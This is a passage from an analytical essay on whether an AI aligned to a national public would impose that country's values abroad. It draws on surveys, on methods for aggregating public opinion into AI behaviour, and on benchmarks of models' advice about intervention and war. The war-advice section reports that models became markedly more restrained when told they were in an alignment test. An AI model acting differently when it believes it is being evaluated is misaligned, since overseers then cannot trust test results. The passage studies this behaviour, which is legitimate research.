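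These links were strongest in rich countries, especially Western ones. On a four-point scale, people in rich Western countries who scored 50 were about 0.37 points more favourable to helping the global poor than people who scored 0. In low- and middle-income countries, the difference was about 0.14 points. The difference in views on the military was about 0.25 points in rich countries, whether Western or not, and close to zero in poorer ones. Local restrictions kept interviewers in China from asking about government policy, so the survey doesn't show whether Chinese universalists want a weaker military.

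A person can want a weaker military and still want to influence other societies. Concern for foreigners may make people dislike armies, but in the 2013 experiment, the same concern led cosmopolitan Americans to support democracy promotion.

### Can both sides be right?

Researchers usually test whether someone is a moral objectivist by describing two people who disagree about a moral question and asking whether both can be right. Suppose Anna says it is wrong to help a dying patient end his life, and Ben says it isn't. Respondents who say at least one of them must be mistaken count as objectivists, while those who say each can be right by their own standards count as relativists.

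In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues review evidence that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative. In research by Goodwin and Darley, 83 percent gave objectivist answers about robbery, but only 17 percent about euthanasia. More recent studies have tended to find relativist answers more common overall, although philosophers long assumed that most people are objectivists.

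To predict what a public would want to change abroad, an AI would therefore have to ask about each practice separately rather than classify the whole public as objectivist or relativist. The same people might think that a foreign euthanasia law is a matter for the society that passed it, but that a foreign government's seizure of a minority's homes is simply wrong.

#### Agreement at home

People are more likely to treat a moral view as objective when they think most of their society shares it. Goodwin and Darley also varied how much agreement people believed there was, and found that believing there was more led to more objectivist answers. One reason may be that people take agreement as a sign of truth, as it often is in science. Another, Moss and colleagues suggest, is that people lose few friends by being uncompromising about a view that nearly everyone around them holds.

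Either way, this could make an AI aligned to one country more likely to impose that country's values on others. If nearly all Americans opposed jailing people for blasphemy, they would tend to see their view as true for everyone, while people in a country where nearly everyone supported it could be equally certain of the opposite. Each public would have mistaken agreement at home for agreement among everyone affected, and an AI that learned from only one of them would never find out that the other disagreed.

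Researchers have found objectivist answers outside the West too. In *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2015), Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues compared Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants and found very similar patterns in which statements each group treated as objective. In all three groups, people's answers depended on their age, how strongly they held an opinion and how much their society agreed about the issue. This is evidence against the idea that only Westerners believe in moral truths that hold for everyone. But the study had no American group, and people can show similar patterns of objectivity while holding different moral views.

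#### Disagreeing with distant cultures

An experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues seemed to show that people become more relativist about distant societies. Participants were more willing to say that both sides could be right when one belonged to a traditional warrior tribe or was an alien who cared only about making pentagons. If this were true of real foreign countries, it would make imposing national values abroad less likely.

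Sousa and colleagues later cast doubt on the finding, suggesting that participants assumed someone from a remote culture had not fully understood the act. If so, a participant might think that the tribesman and her neighbour could both be right because they were judging different things. She could still think the tribesman would be wrong if he understood what her neighbour meant and disagreed. An AI acting for her might then try to explain what her neighbour meant, rather than leave the tribesman to his own view.

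### How people judge objectivists

Many people see objectivism as intolerant. Moss and colleagues told 210 Americans how a man called John had answered the question about moral disagreement, and randomly varied whether he gave the objectivist or the relativist answer. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathetic, had a better moral character, and would make a better neighbour, colleague or friend.

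A second experiment asked 200 people to judge an objectivist and a relativist side by side, with similar results. Participants thought the objectivist was more likely to consider them bad people if they disagreed with him. They also thought he took morality more seriously, a difference the first experiment had not clearly shown.

These experiments measured reputation, so they don't establish that objectivists behave less tolerantly. Other research has found, though, that people who see a moral question as objective tend to feel less comfortable with someone who disagrees about it, even after accounting for the strength of their own view. But feeling uncomfortable with a neighbour is very different from wanting to change a foreign country's laws.

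Moss and colleagues think people may call morality relative or objective partly to show whether they will tolerate disagreement. In a later experiment, participants chose different answers depending on whether they were trying to impress someone who shared their moral view or someone who opposed it. But participants' answers did not change when the researchers only told them that such a person would evaluate them. The wish to make a good impression may therefore influence ordinary answers less than the theory suggests.

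If the theory is even partly right, an AI should be careful about treating a relativist answer as permission to leave other societies alone, or an objectivist answer as an instruction to change them. For example, a diplomat might say "both can be right" to keep a conversation friendly and still vote for sanctions.

#### Misunderstood questions

Many respondents also misunderstand what researchers are asking. In a follow-up study by Moss and colleagues, participants read statements from people who explicitly said their view applied to all moral issues, but 42 percent thought at least one of these people meant only some issues. The results did not change when the researchers excluded these participants, but such a common mistake shows how hard it is to ask about morality in general.

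The 42 percent had misread someone else's view. Critics of the standard test worry that people also misread the test when giving their own views. A respondent might say that Anna and Ben can both be right about euthanasia because she imagines that Anna's patient could recover and Ben's could not. She might instead mean that both are entitled to an opinion, or that nobody knows the answer. She could hold any of these views and still believe that each case has one right answer for everyone, but researchers would count her as a relativist.

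People disagree about which questions are moral. In research that Moss and colleagues cite, large minorities did not class abortion, robbing a bank or shooting into a crowd as moral issues. Percentages from this literature are therefore rough, and comparisons between countries are rougher because they also depend on translation.

### Four types of citizen

The two traits combine in four ways. The table shows how each type of person would probably respond to the country that is short of food and jails people for blasphemy.

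| | Thinks the law is wrong everywhere | Thinks the law can be right for that society |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares equally about foreigners and compatriots** | Sends food and tries to end the law (may impose) | Sends food and leaves the law alone (helps without converting) |
| **Cares mainly about compatriots** | Condemns the law but does little about it (judges without acting) | Sends little food and ignores the law (stays away) |

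The surveys described here did not measure both traits in the same people, so any estimate of how common each type is can only be a rough guess. About 26 percent of the global sample always split the money equally. If these people were as objectivist as the participants in Goodwin and Darley's research, about 4 percent of everyone would be both universalist and objectivist about euthanasia, and about 22 percent would be both universalist and objectivist about robbery. The size of the group most likely to impose its values therefore depends heavily on the practice.

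#### Exceptions to the table

An objectivist who cares about foreigners need not impose her values on them. She may believe that everyone has a right to live under laws that their own society accepts. She would then try to persuade the country to repeal its blasphemy law but would not force it to. She would be tolerating a law she thinks is wrong, which a relativist who sees nothing wrong with it cannot do.

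Relativism doesn't guarantee restraint either, since it includes no rule that societies must leave each other alone. Someone who thinks that right and wrong depend on each society's standards may find that her own society's standards require her to stop blasphemy trials abroad.

Helping people without converting them is hard when their society is divided. The man in jail for blasphemy presumably doesn't share the majority's view of the law. A relativist who cares about him as much as about her compatriots has to decide whether to apply his standards, his neighbours' or his government's. If she applies his, she has a reason to get him out, and an AI acting for her could end up breaking the law it was supposed to leave alone.

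#### When helping becomes cheap

Lower costs would affect the four types differently. Suppose a woman would pay up to $100 to free a compatriot jailed for blasphemy, and a foreigner counts a quarter as much to her, so she would pay up to $25 to free him. If freeing the foreigner costs $50, she condemns the law but does nothing. If an AI cuts the cost to $5, she pays to free him, even though she is no more altruistic than before.

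Making intervention easier would not persuade a relativist who sees nothing wrong with a foreign law to support changing it. Once intervention is easy, foreigners' protection depends on the public believing that their way of life is acceptable, or that they have a right to keep it even if it isn't. The money-splitting questions measure neither belief. The standard test of objectivism measures the first belief only roughly and doesn't measure the second.

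### How little is known about support for intervention

Researchers have published little on whether either trait makes people support intervention abroad. The nearest evidence on altruistic universalism concerns foreign aid, the military and the democratic values of cosmopolitan Americans. Research on objectivism is mostly about tolerance between individuals. A person who would refuse to share a flat with someone who defends blasphemy laws might still think her government has no right to abolish such laws in another country.

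There is also too little evidence to place the American and Chinese publics in the table. Chinese respondents shared less with strangers than Americans did, and the Chinese participants in the study by Beebe and colleagues treated moral statements as objective much as Poles and Ecuadorians did. If both results hold for the Chinese public, it may contain relatively many people who judge foreign practices but don't act on that judgement. That would be consistent with the limited support for exporting China's model, but this restraint would then depend on how much people had to give up to act.

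## What happens when public opinion is turned into AI behaviour

To build an AI that served the American or Chinese public, developers would need a way to turn many people's opinions into one pattern of behaviour. They could train a model on citizens' ratings, train it to reproduce survey results, or give it rules written by a panel of citizens. Each method leaves out some of what people think, and the omission can determine what the AI does abroad.

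### Learning from ratings

Developers already train chatbots on ratings, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers then train the model to produce answers with high scores. As Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Collective Constitutional AI*, many versions of this process draw on the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is:

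e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If 60 percent of American raters prefer advice to stay out of a foreign dictatorship over advice to overthrow the dictator, the formula puts the two scores about 0.4 apart. The gap would be the same if the 60 percent barely cared and the other 40 percent cared intensely. Because training rewards whichever answer scores higher, a modest majority of raters can produce a model that almost always advises staying out.

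The ratings don't include reasons either, so developers can't use them to tell principled objections to overthrowing the dictator from practical ones. Developers could ask raters about cases where success is certain, but they would still have only American opinions about what should happen to another country.

### Matching survey answers

Developers could instead train a model until its answers match survey results. If 30 percent of a population gives some answer, the model should give it 30 percent of the time. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for existing models, checking whether the distribution of their answers to World Values Survey questions is closer to one country's than another's.

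Matching the spread of public answers preserves minority opinions, but it works better for describing a public than for acting on its behalf. In the RealClear poll, 24 percent of American voters wanted to get involved in changing dictatorships and 56 percent wanted to stay out. A model that matched those figures and acted on one randomly drawn answer for each of 50 dictatorships would interfere in about 12 of them. Hardly any voter would want a policy chosen by lottery. If the model followed the most common answer instead, it would stay out of all 50, and the 24 percent would have no influence.

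A model matched to public opinion can reflect how strongly people feel only if the survey measured it, and few surveys record people's reasons. The model also reproduces the effects of the survey's wording, so one trained on RealClear's question that mentioned allies would interfere in about 27 of the 50 dictatorships instead of 12. People in those dictatorships would have no say unless developers surveyed them too and decided how much their answers should count.

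### Rules written by a public panel

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how the AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

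Software then divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. They reworded these statements as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful", for example, and trained a model to follow them.

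Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes almost anything controversial. To reach the 0.723 cutoff, a statement needs agreement from about 85 percent of each group. Views on promoting democracy would rarely qualify. Even the Reagan Institute's statement about a moral obligation to stand up for human rights and democracy, which 83 percent of Americans accepted, would score only 0.69 if both groups agreed with it equally. Staying out of other countries' affairs, with 56 percent support, would score 0.31. The cutoff would differ for another set of statements, but a panel like this could easily produce rules that don't mention foreign intervention, and the model would then have to rely on its other training.

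A vote to agree counts the same however strongly the voter feels, and voters don't give reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects only minorities on the panel, and people abroad don't vote. A rule that the AI should work to end blasphemy laws everywhere would score 0.81 and pass if 90 percent of both American groups supported it. If the calculation included a third group, from a country where only 10 percent agreed, the score would fall to 0.08.

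The exercise also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. For example, a panel might approve one rule about defending human rights and another about respecting other cultures, and the two would conflict over blasphemy laws.

#### Following the public's rules or sharing its opinions

Huang and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in having Anthropic's rules instead of the public's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The panel had asked for impartiality, so following its rules made the model less representative of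 Americans' opinions.

People could tell pollsters they favour promoting democracy abroad and still want their AI to stay neutral between political systems. Developers would then have to choose between following the public's views on foreign policy and following its views on how AI should behave. A survey on only one of these would not reveal the conflict.

### National values in official and company documents

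Governments and companies, rather than citizens' panels, set most of the rules for current models. According to Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Those are the Communist Party's values rather than the public's. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for leading open models founded on American values. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* argues that implementing the plan should include testing models on foreign policy. Drexel thinks the United States has made a less concerted effort than China to shape the values of its AI, and quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wants American values to be "the values of the world". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is closer to pluralism. The company wants Claude to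 act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different worldviews could accept, and to prioritise not undermining human oversight.

### How models advise on intervention

Researchers have seldom tested AI on foreign policy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy or a close substitute. Five dealt with real-world situations, and the other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy. None had democracy promotion as its main subject. The count is slightly low because the five real-world papers don't include a large benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI.

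*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, reforms in a weak country threaten the economic interests of a stronger one, and the model must advise the stronger country whether to stay out, intervene covertly or intervene overtly. The pairs of countries include Guatemala and the United States, and Ukraine and Russia.

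When the intervention scenarios offered three options, every model recommended some intervention most of the time. GPT-4o, the least interventionist, recommended staying out in 28.6 percent of cases. Qwen2 72B and two Llama models chose the strongest intervention about half the time or more. The differences between models on intervention were small enough to be due to chance.

These results are a poor measure of support for regime change. Half of the three-option scenarios were about natural disasters or aid to war zones, where "intervention" meant sending help. Only a quarter were about foreign regimes, and in those, both propping up a government and undermining it counted as intervention. A model could therefore score as highly interventionist by choosing to send disaster relief.

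The advice also depended on which country was asking. Models tended to recommend less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States, Britain and India. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of cases. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India.

CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not differ significantly from other models on intervention. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

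#### Nuclear programmes

A newer benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios, asking every question five times. Twenty-five of the scenarios concerned intervention against another country's nuclear programme, and in these all the models chose a moderate intervention most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended no intervention 48 percent of the time and a strong one less than 1 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended a strong intervention most often of the eight, at 9 percent. Developers have since released successors to both models and to GPT-5.2, which was also tested.

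The answers were not very stable. A model gave the same answer all five times it was asked for only 63 percent of the questions about other countries' nuclear programmes. A government that asked once could get advice that the model would not give again.

Models also seem to draw on the existing policies of the country they are advising. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model told to advise China may therefore be imitating the Chinese government, regardless of what Chinese citizens think.

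#### What makes models willing to start a war

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, ran a conjoint experiment on 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models). Each model played a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to make another government change a policy. Five features of the war could each be high or low, which gave 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not start the war) to 100 (definitely start it).

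The average rating was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war.

The table shows how much raising each feature from low to high changed a model's willingness. The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how widely a model's ratings normally vary.

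| Feature | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Support at home | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Without the extra sentence, the probability of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. Much of their reluctance to recommend war was therefore practical, and an AI that predicted an easy win would recommend it more readily. With the sentence, civilian victims had the most influence on 12 models, mainly because success and support at home had less influence than before. The influence of civilian victims did not clearly change.

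Telling a model that it is in a safety test would thus make it look more restrained than it might be in use. It would also give a misleading picture of what could change the model's position.

The experiment gave the models no information about whether the other country was a democracy or whether its people wanted the policy to change, though both matter for spreading values. The ratings also don't show how a model would advise on gentler means, such as funding an opposition party.

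### Chinese and American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found that Chinese and American models don't differ in their moral values as much as Chinese and American people do, which suggests that models don't simply absorb the values of the country that made them. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about morality and compared the answers with those of people in both countries. One questionnaire asked how justifiable 19 actions were, such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had answered it.

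All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questionnaire about the 19 actions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only 0.03 smaller in Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese citizen, narrowed the gap only a little. The tests included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, all of which now have successors.

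The models' answers resembled Americans' mainly in rating homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable, than Chinese respondents did. These are opinions about private morality, and the questionnaires did not cover whether anyone should export a political system. A model can rate homosexuality as justifiable without supporting changes to another country's laws on it. But if a developer built an AI for the Chinese public from one of these models and did not correct for these differences, the AI might treat many Chinese citizens' views as needing to change.

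#### The language of the question

The language of a question also affects a model's answer. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models leaned towards Russia or Ukraine in different languages and compared the results with a Pew survey of 35 countries. Models tended to lean more towards Russia in the languages of countries where more people liked Russia (a correlation of 0.57). The models may have picked up public opinion from texts in those languages. But their leanings also correlated, more weakly, with governments' votes on Ukraine at the United Nations, so the models may have learned partly from official statements and state media.

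A short argument can sometimes change a model's answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, agreed that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. It reversed its answer when given a brief counterargument. An AI that had to judge whether a foreign population wanted democracy could be just as easy to sway, and a government with a stake in the judgment would have a strong incentive to supply the argument.

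### Comparing models with the public

Few of the questions put to models match the ones pollsters ask, so similar numbers can be misleading. GPT-4o recommended some form of intervention in about 71 percent of the three-option scenarios, and 71 percent of American voters told RealClear they would intervene against a dictator who was killing large numbers of people. The match is a coincidence, because many of GPT-4o's scenarios were about disaster relief. An average rating of 20.7 for starting a war also doesn't mean that 20.7 percent of models would start one.

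The comparison is more useful for showing what changes people's minds. The models gave more weight to success than to economic cost or military victims, and success also mattered more than cost in the experiment on Chinese support for using force against Taiwan. Americans in Dill and Schubiger's experiment seemed to give military casualties more weight than the models did, but they were thinking of their own troops, while the text given to the models mentioned only "military victims", which could mean either side.

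Models and people also both react to who supports a policy. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that models rated the same policy differently depending on which state or bloc endorsed it. Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement of a security policy. Americans were more willing to interfere in a foreign election when they read that Russia was involved. Models could have learned this reaction from what Americans write, but it could also be a reasonable inference that a policy Russia likes may have hidden drawbacks.

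#### Where the differences come from

These models' developers were not trying to represent a nation's foreign policy views, so a gap between a model's views and a national public's does not show that basing an AI on public opinion fails. The gap could come from the texts the model learned from, the ratings and rules used in later training, or the wording of the test.

Training text probably explains some of the American slant. Haslett and colleagues point out that about half the text on the internet is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones; OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this. Later training probably adds to the slant, because developers teach models to be harmless, and Americans put more emphasis on avoiding harm than Chinese respondents do. These explanations are tentative, since companies keep most of their training data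 secret.

The wording of a test can greatly affect its results on its own. In Chupilkin's war experiment, one sentence lowered the average rating by 13 points, although each model's training was the same in both conditions. A researcher who used only one version of the question could mistake the effect of the wording for a disagreement between the model and the public.

Developers could isolate the effect of the rules by building on Huang and colleagues' pair of models. They could train copies of one model on the same text and ratings, then give one copy rules from an American panel, another rules from a Chinese panel, and a third the company's own rules. They would ask all three whether to intervene in the same imaginary countries, varying the cost, the chance of success and whether the people there agreed. If the copies gave different advice, the rules would be the cause. If they gave the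 same advice, and it differed from what both panels had said they wanted, the earlier training would be the more likely cause.

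## Would an AI aligned to a public impose, tolerate or ignore

What an AI built to serve a public would do abroad depends on what the citizens want and on how the AI combines their wishes. A simple rule describes one citizen's wishes. She supports a means of spreading her country's values if:

p × V > C + w × o

As before, p is the chance that the means works, V is how much she values the outcome, and C is what she gives up for it. The rule now also accounts for the other society's refusal. Her refusal weight, w, is how much she minds overriding people who don't want to change. The override, o, is how far the means overrides them, from 0 if they stay free to say no to 1 if they have no say. Election advice that a government can ignore has an override near 0, and an invasion has one of 1.

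If a citizen's w is zero, all her objections are practical. A high w reflects a principled objection, but a large enough V can outweigh it. Some people think no benefit could justify overriding a refusal. No value of w can represent that view, so an AI would have to treat it as a limit on what it may do.

### A public of 100 people

A hypothetical public of 100 people consists of 30 promoters, who badly want another country to change, 40 objectors, who would like it to change but care more about its right to refuse, and 30 bystanders, who hardly care. The table shows how much one person in each group gains or loses from three policies, and the total for all 100. All the numbers are invented.

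| Policy | Promoter (V = 6, w = 2) | Objector (V = 2, w = 5) | Bystander (V = 0.2, w = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force today (C = 5, p = 0.3, o = 1) | −5.2 | −9.4 | −4.9 | −680 |
| Free force that is sure to work (C = 0, p = 1, o = 1) | +4 | −3 | +0.2 | +6 |
| Free persuasion (C = 0, p = 0.5, o = 0.1) | +2.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +107 |

Today all 100 people oppose force. If an AI makes force free and certain to succeed, 60 favour it and 40 oppose it, although nobody's values have changed. But half of those 60 are bystanders, who value the outcome a thirtieth as much as the promoters do. If the bystanders don't bother to vote, force loses 30 to 40.

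An AI could add up gains and losses instead of counting votes. The promoters' total gain of 120 then cancels the objectors' total loss of 120, leaving only the bystanders' gain of 6. For this public, the total for any policy is 266p − 260o − 100C. Free force therefore has a positive total only if its chance of success is above about 98 percent. Raising the objectors' refusal weight from 5 to 5.2 would also make the total negative.

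Everyone supports free persuasion, and an AI that added up gains would prefer it to force, because its total is +107 and the total for force is +6. But in a vote between the two, 60 people would choose force, because promoters and bystanders both prefer the policy that is more likely to work. Persuasion also fails half the time, and the AI would then use force, because its total would still be +6.

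Persuasion can also become an imposition. Suppose the AI learned to persuade people every time, but left them so little chance to think that the override rose to 0.5. Each objector would now lose 0.5, yet the total would rise from 107 to 136. An AI that maximised the total would replace a policy that every citizen supported with one that 40 opposed.

### Where real numbers could come from

Existing research gives only a rough idea of each term.

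| Term | Closest existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of the outcome | 36 percent of Americans call helping other countries build democracies very important | What they would give up for it |
| p, chance of success | Studies of past sanctions and interventions | Estimates for a very capable AI |
| C, cost | Budgets, casualties and experiments that vary them | Answers from people who would pay the cost themselves |
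| w, refusal weight | 64 percent of Americans in 2005 would have accepted an Iraqi constitution based partly on Islamic law | Answers about a free and certain policy that most people in the other country reject |
| o, override | Surveys of which political systems people want | Whether they would accept one from a foreign power |

The refusal weight is the most serious gap, because it is the main thing that could prevent a policy that costs nothing. Researchers could estimate it by asking respondents about a free policy that gives the other society no say, and varying the policy's chance of success. If a respondent switches from no to yes when the chance passes 50 percent, her w is half her V.

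That gives the ratio for one person. To add up a whole public's wishes, an AI would also need to know whether one person's 6 is a wish three times as strong as another's 2. The economist John Harsanyi gave a partial answer in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, where he uses the risks people will take for something as a sign of how much they want it. For example, someone who risked his life escaping from a despotic government to go to university must want an education very much. Few citizens have ever risked anything to change a foreign country, so this evidence doesn't exist for most of them.

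### The case for expecting it to impose

If most opposition to spreading values is practical, an AI that makes spreading them easy will remove most of that opposition. In experiments and real interventions, support has tended to rise when people expected force to succeed. With little opposition left, a small group with strong wishes could decide the policy. If the 40 objectors were bystanders, force with no practical drawbacks would have unanimous support and a total of +134, with 120 of that coming from the 30 promoters.

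The prediction therefore depends more on how many people object on principle than on how many promoters there are. After the successful raid on Caracas, 45 percent of Americans still opposed overthrowing Venezuela's president, though perhaps not all on principle.

Promoters may also value a change less if it comes by force. A person who wants Iranians to govern themselves gets only part of what she wants if foreigners choose their government. If force halved the value of the outcome for promoters, from 6 to 3, each would gain 1 instead of 4, and the total for free force would fall from +6 to −84. This reason against force applies mainly to values such as democracy that include people's right to choose. Someone who wanted to spread a religion or one-party rule might be just as happy to see it imposed.

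### The case for expecting it to tolerate

In the invented public of 100, 40 people would still object to force on principle if it were free, and an AI that needed broad agreement before acting could not ignore them. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes a similar rule, under which an AI should follow the preferences a society clearly shares and take no instruction from preferences on which people genuinely disagree. For this public, the AI would have an instruction to use free persuasion but none about force.

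If the public gives the AI no instruction, the AI's owner could still order it to interfere in other countries. A right would be a firmer form of toleration. *Aligned with Whom?* describes rights as a common way for societies to record what they agree on while leaving other choices open. A public could agree that foreign societies have a right to refuse its values, even if its members disagreed about which societies most needed to change. But such rights normally belong to members of the society that grants them, and a public might not extend them to foreigners.

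Toleration is also less likely to rule out gentler means than invasion. If success is certain and costs nothing, the objectors in the example will accept any policy with an override below 0.4. An AI looking for the most effective policy they would accept might not invade, but it might bribe officials or decide which news people in the other country see. Nobody has asked real citizens whether they would count these as small or large overrides.

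### The case for expecting it to take no interest

Americans rank building democracies near the bottom of their foreign policy goals, and only about a third of Chinese respondents want to export their country's model. An AI with limited time might never work on a goal that matters so little to the people it serves.

But a low rank protects other societies only while higher-ranked goals take up the AI's capacity. An AI that could run millions of copies of itself might have capacity left over for low-ranked goals. In the example, each bystander gains 0.2 from free force, which is enough to bring the total to +6.

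Developers could tell the AI to ignore very weak wishes, such as any gain below 0.5 per person. The bystanders would then not count, and the total for free force would be exactly zero. The total would also be zero if the bystanders were indifferent, with a V of 0. In either case, the AI would have no reason to choose between imposing the public's values and refraining, so a slight change in the number of promoters or objectors would decide what it did.

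Even a truly indifferent public could still let its AI interfere for other reasons, such as oil or territory.

### Whether wishes about other people's lives should count

So far the AI has counted every wish its public has. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns against doing this automatically, because people have preferences about others' conduct, including their sexuality and private behaviour. An AI that acted on these preferences could restrict others' freedom.

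The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences because they are about what other people do or get, whereas personal preferences are about what I do or get. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) recounts his example of a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a calculation meant to treat everyone equally should leave out external preferences, because otherwise how well a person does depends partly on how much other people respect him or his way of life.

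The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which a large, prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Adding up everyone's feelings, including the prejudiced ones, favours removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that real people's prejudices are never intense enough to produce this result. Chang answers that they needn't be intense if enough people are prejudiced.

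The same arithmetic would work against small countries. Suppose 300 million people each gained 0.1 from converting a country of 3 million, and each person there lost 5. The total gain would be 30 million and the total loss 15 million, so an AI that gave foreigners full weight would still convert them.

#### Objections to leaving them out

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. If an American's strongest wish is for Afghan girls to be able to go to school, an AI following Dworkin's rule would ignore that wish but still count her wish for a new car.

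Dworkin later gave a different argument. A Nazi wants Jews to count for less, but a calculation that treats everyone equally already assumes this is wrong, so it can't be neutral about his wish. Chang thinks counting the wish would turn the person doing the calculation into a "political pollster" who carries out opinions he believes to be false, but that it wouldn't be a logical contradiction. Chang accepts a modified version of Dworkin's distinction.

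Dworkin's later argument works better against counting preferences that come from contempt than against counting those that come from concern. The woman who wants Afghan girls to go to school isn't asking for anyone to count for less. Harsanyi proposed a narrower rule that would respect this difference by excluding only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that moral duties rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. An AI using this rule would ignore an American's wish to punish Iranians but count her wish to free them.

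That would remove the hostility that seems to motivate some American support for sanctions and force, but well-meaning people can impose their values too. Harsanyi later went further in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). He wrote that all external preferences should be excluded from the total, and that asking a competent adult to live by our values instead of his own would be a morally unacceptable imposition.

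#### What the exclusion would remove

Dworkin's rule would remove the promoters' reason to impose democracy on another country, unless they expected to benefit from it themselves. It would also remove the objectors' reason not to, because respect for a foreign society's refusal is also a wish about how other people are treated. With V and w both gone, only the cost would remain, so the AI would reject any policy that cost its citizens something and be indifferent to one that cost them nothing.

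An AI that excluded external preferences would still act on personal ones, such as an American's wish to be safe from a foreign bomb or to buy cheap petrol. The objectors' tolerance could no longer restrain it, because that tolerance is also an external preference. Excluding these preferences therefore protects foreigners from people who want to convert them, but not from people who want something else from them, unless the AI also counts the foreigners' own interests.

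The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* notes that the distinction can also be hard to apply. A Pole might want Russia to become a democracy because he thinks democracies don't invade their neighbours. He then has a wish about Russians and a wish about his own safety, and a survey would record both as one answer.

#### Rights and unanimous wishes

External preferences can also make it impossible to both respect everyone's rights and do what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen showed this with two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

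Sen's example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and one book. If each man has a right to decide what he reads, Lewd reading the book is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. So Lewd should have the book, even though both men would rather Prude had it. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's result to chatbots whose raters disagree about whether to call a political party fascist. An AI serving two countries could face the same conflict between rights and shared preferences if each country had a right to run its own affairs but also cared about how the other lived.

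Chang's solution is to let people give up their rights by agreement. Prude could agree to read the book, and two countries could make a treaty in which each changed a law the other disliked. An AI could help the countries find such an agreement without imposing anything, provided both were really free to refuse.

### Present wishes or idealised ones

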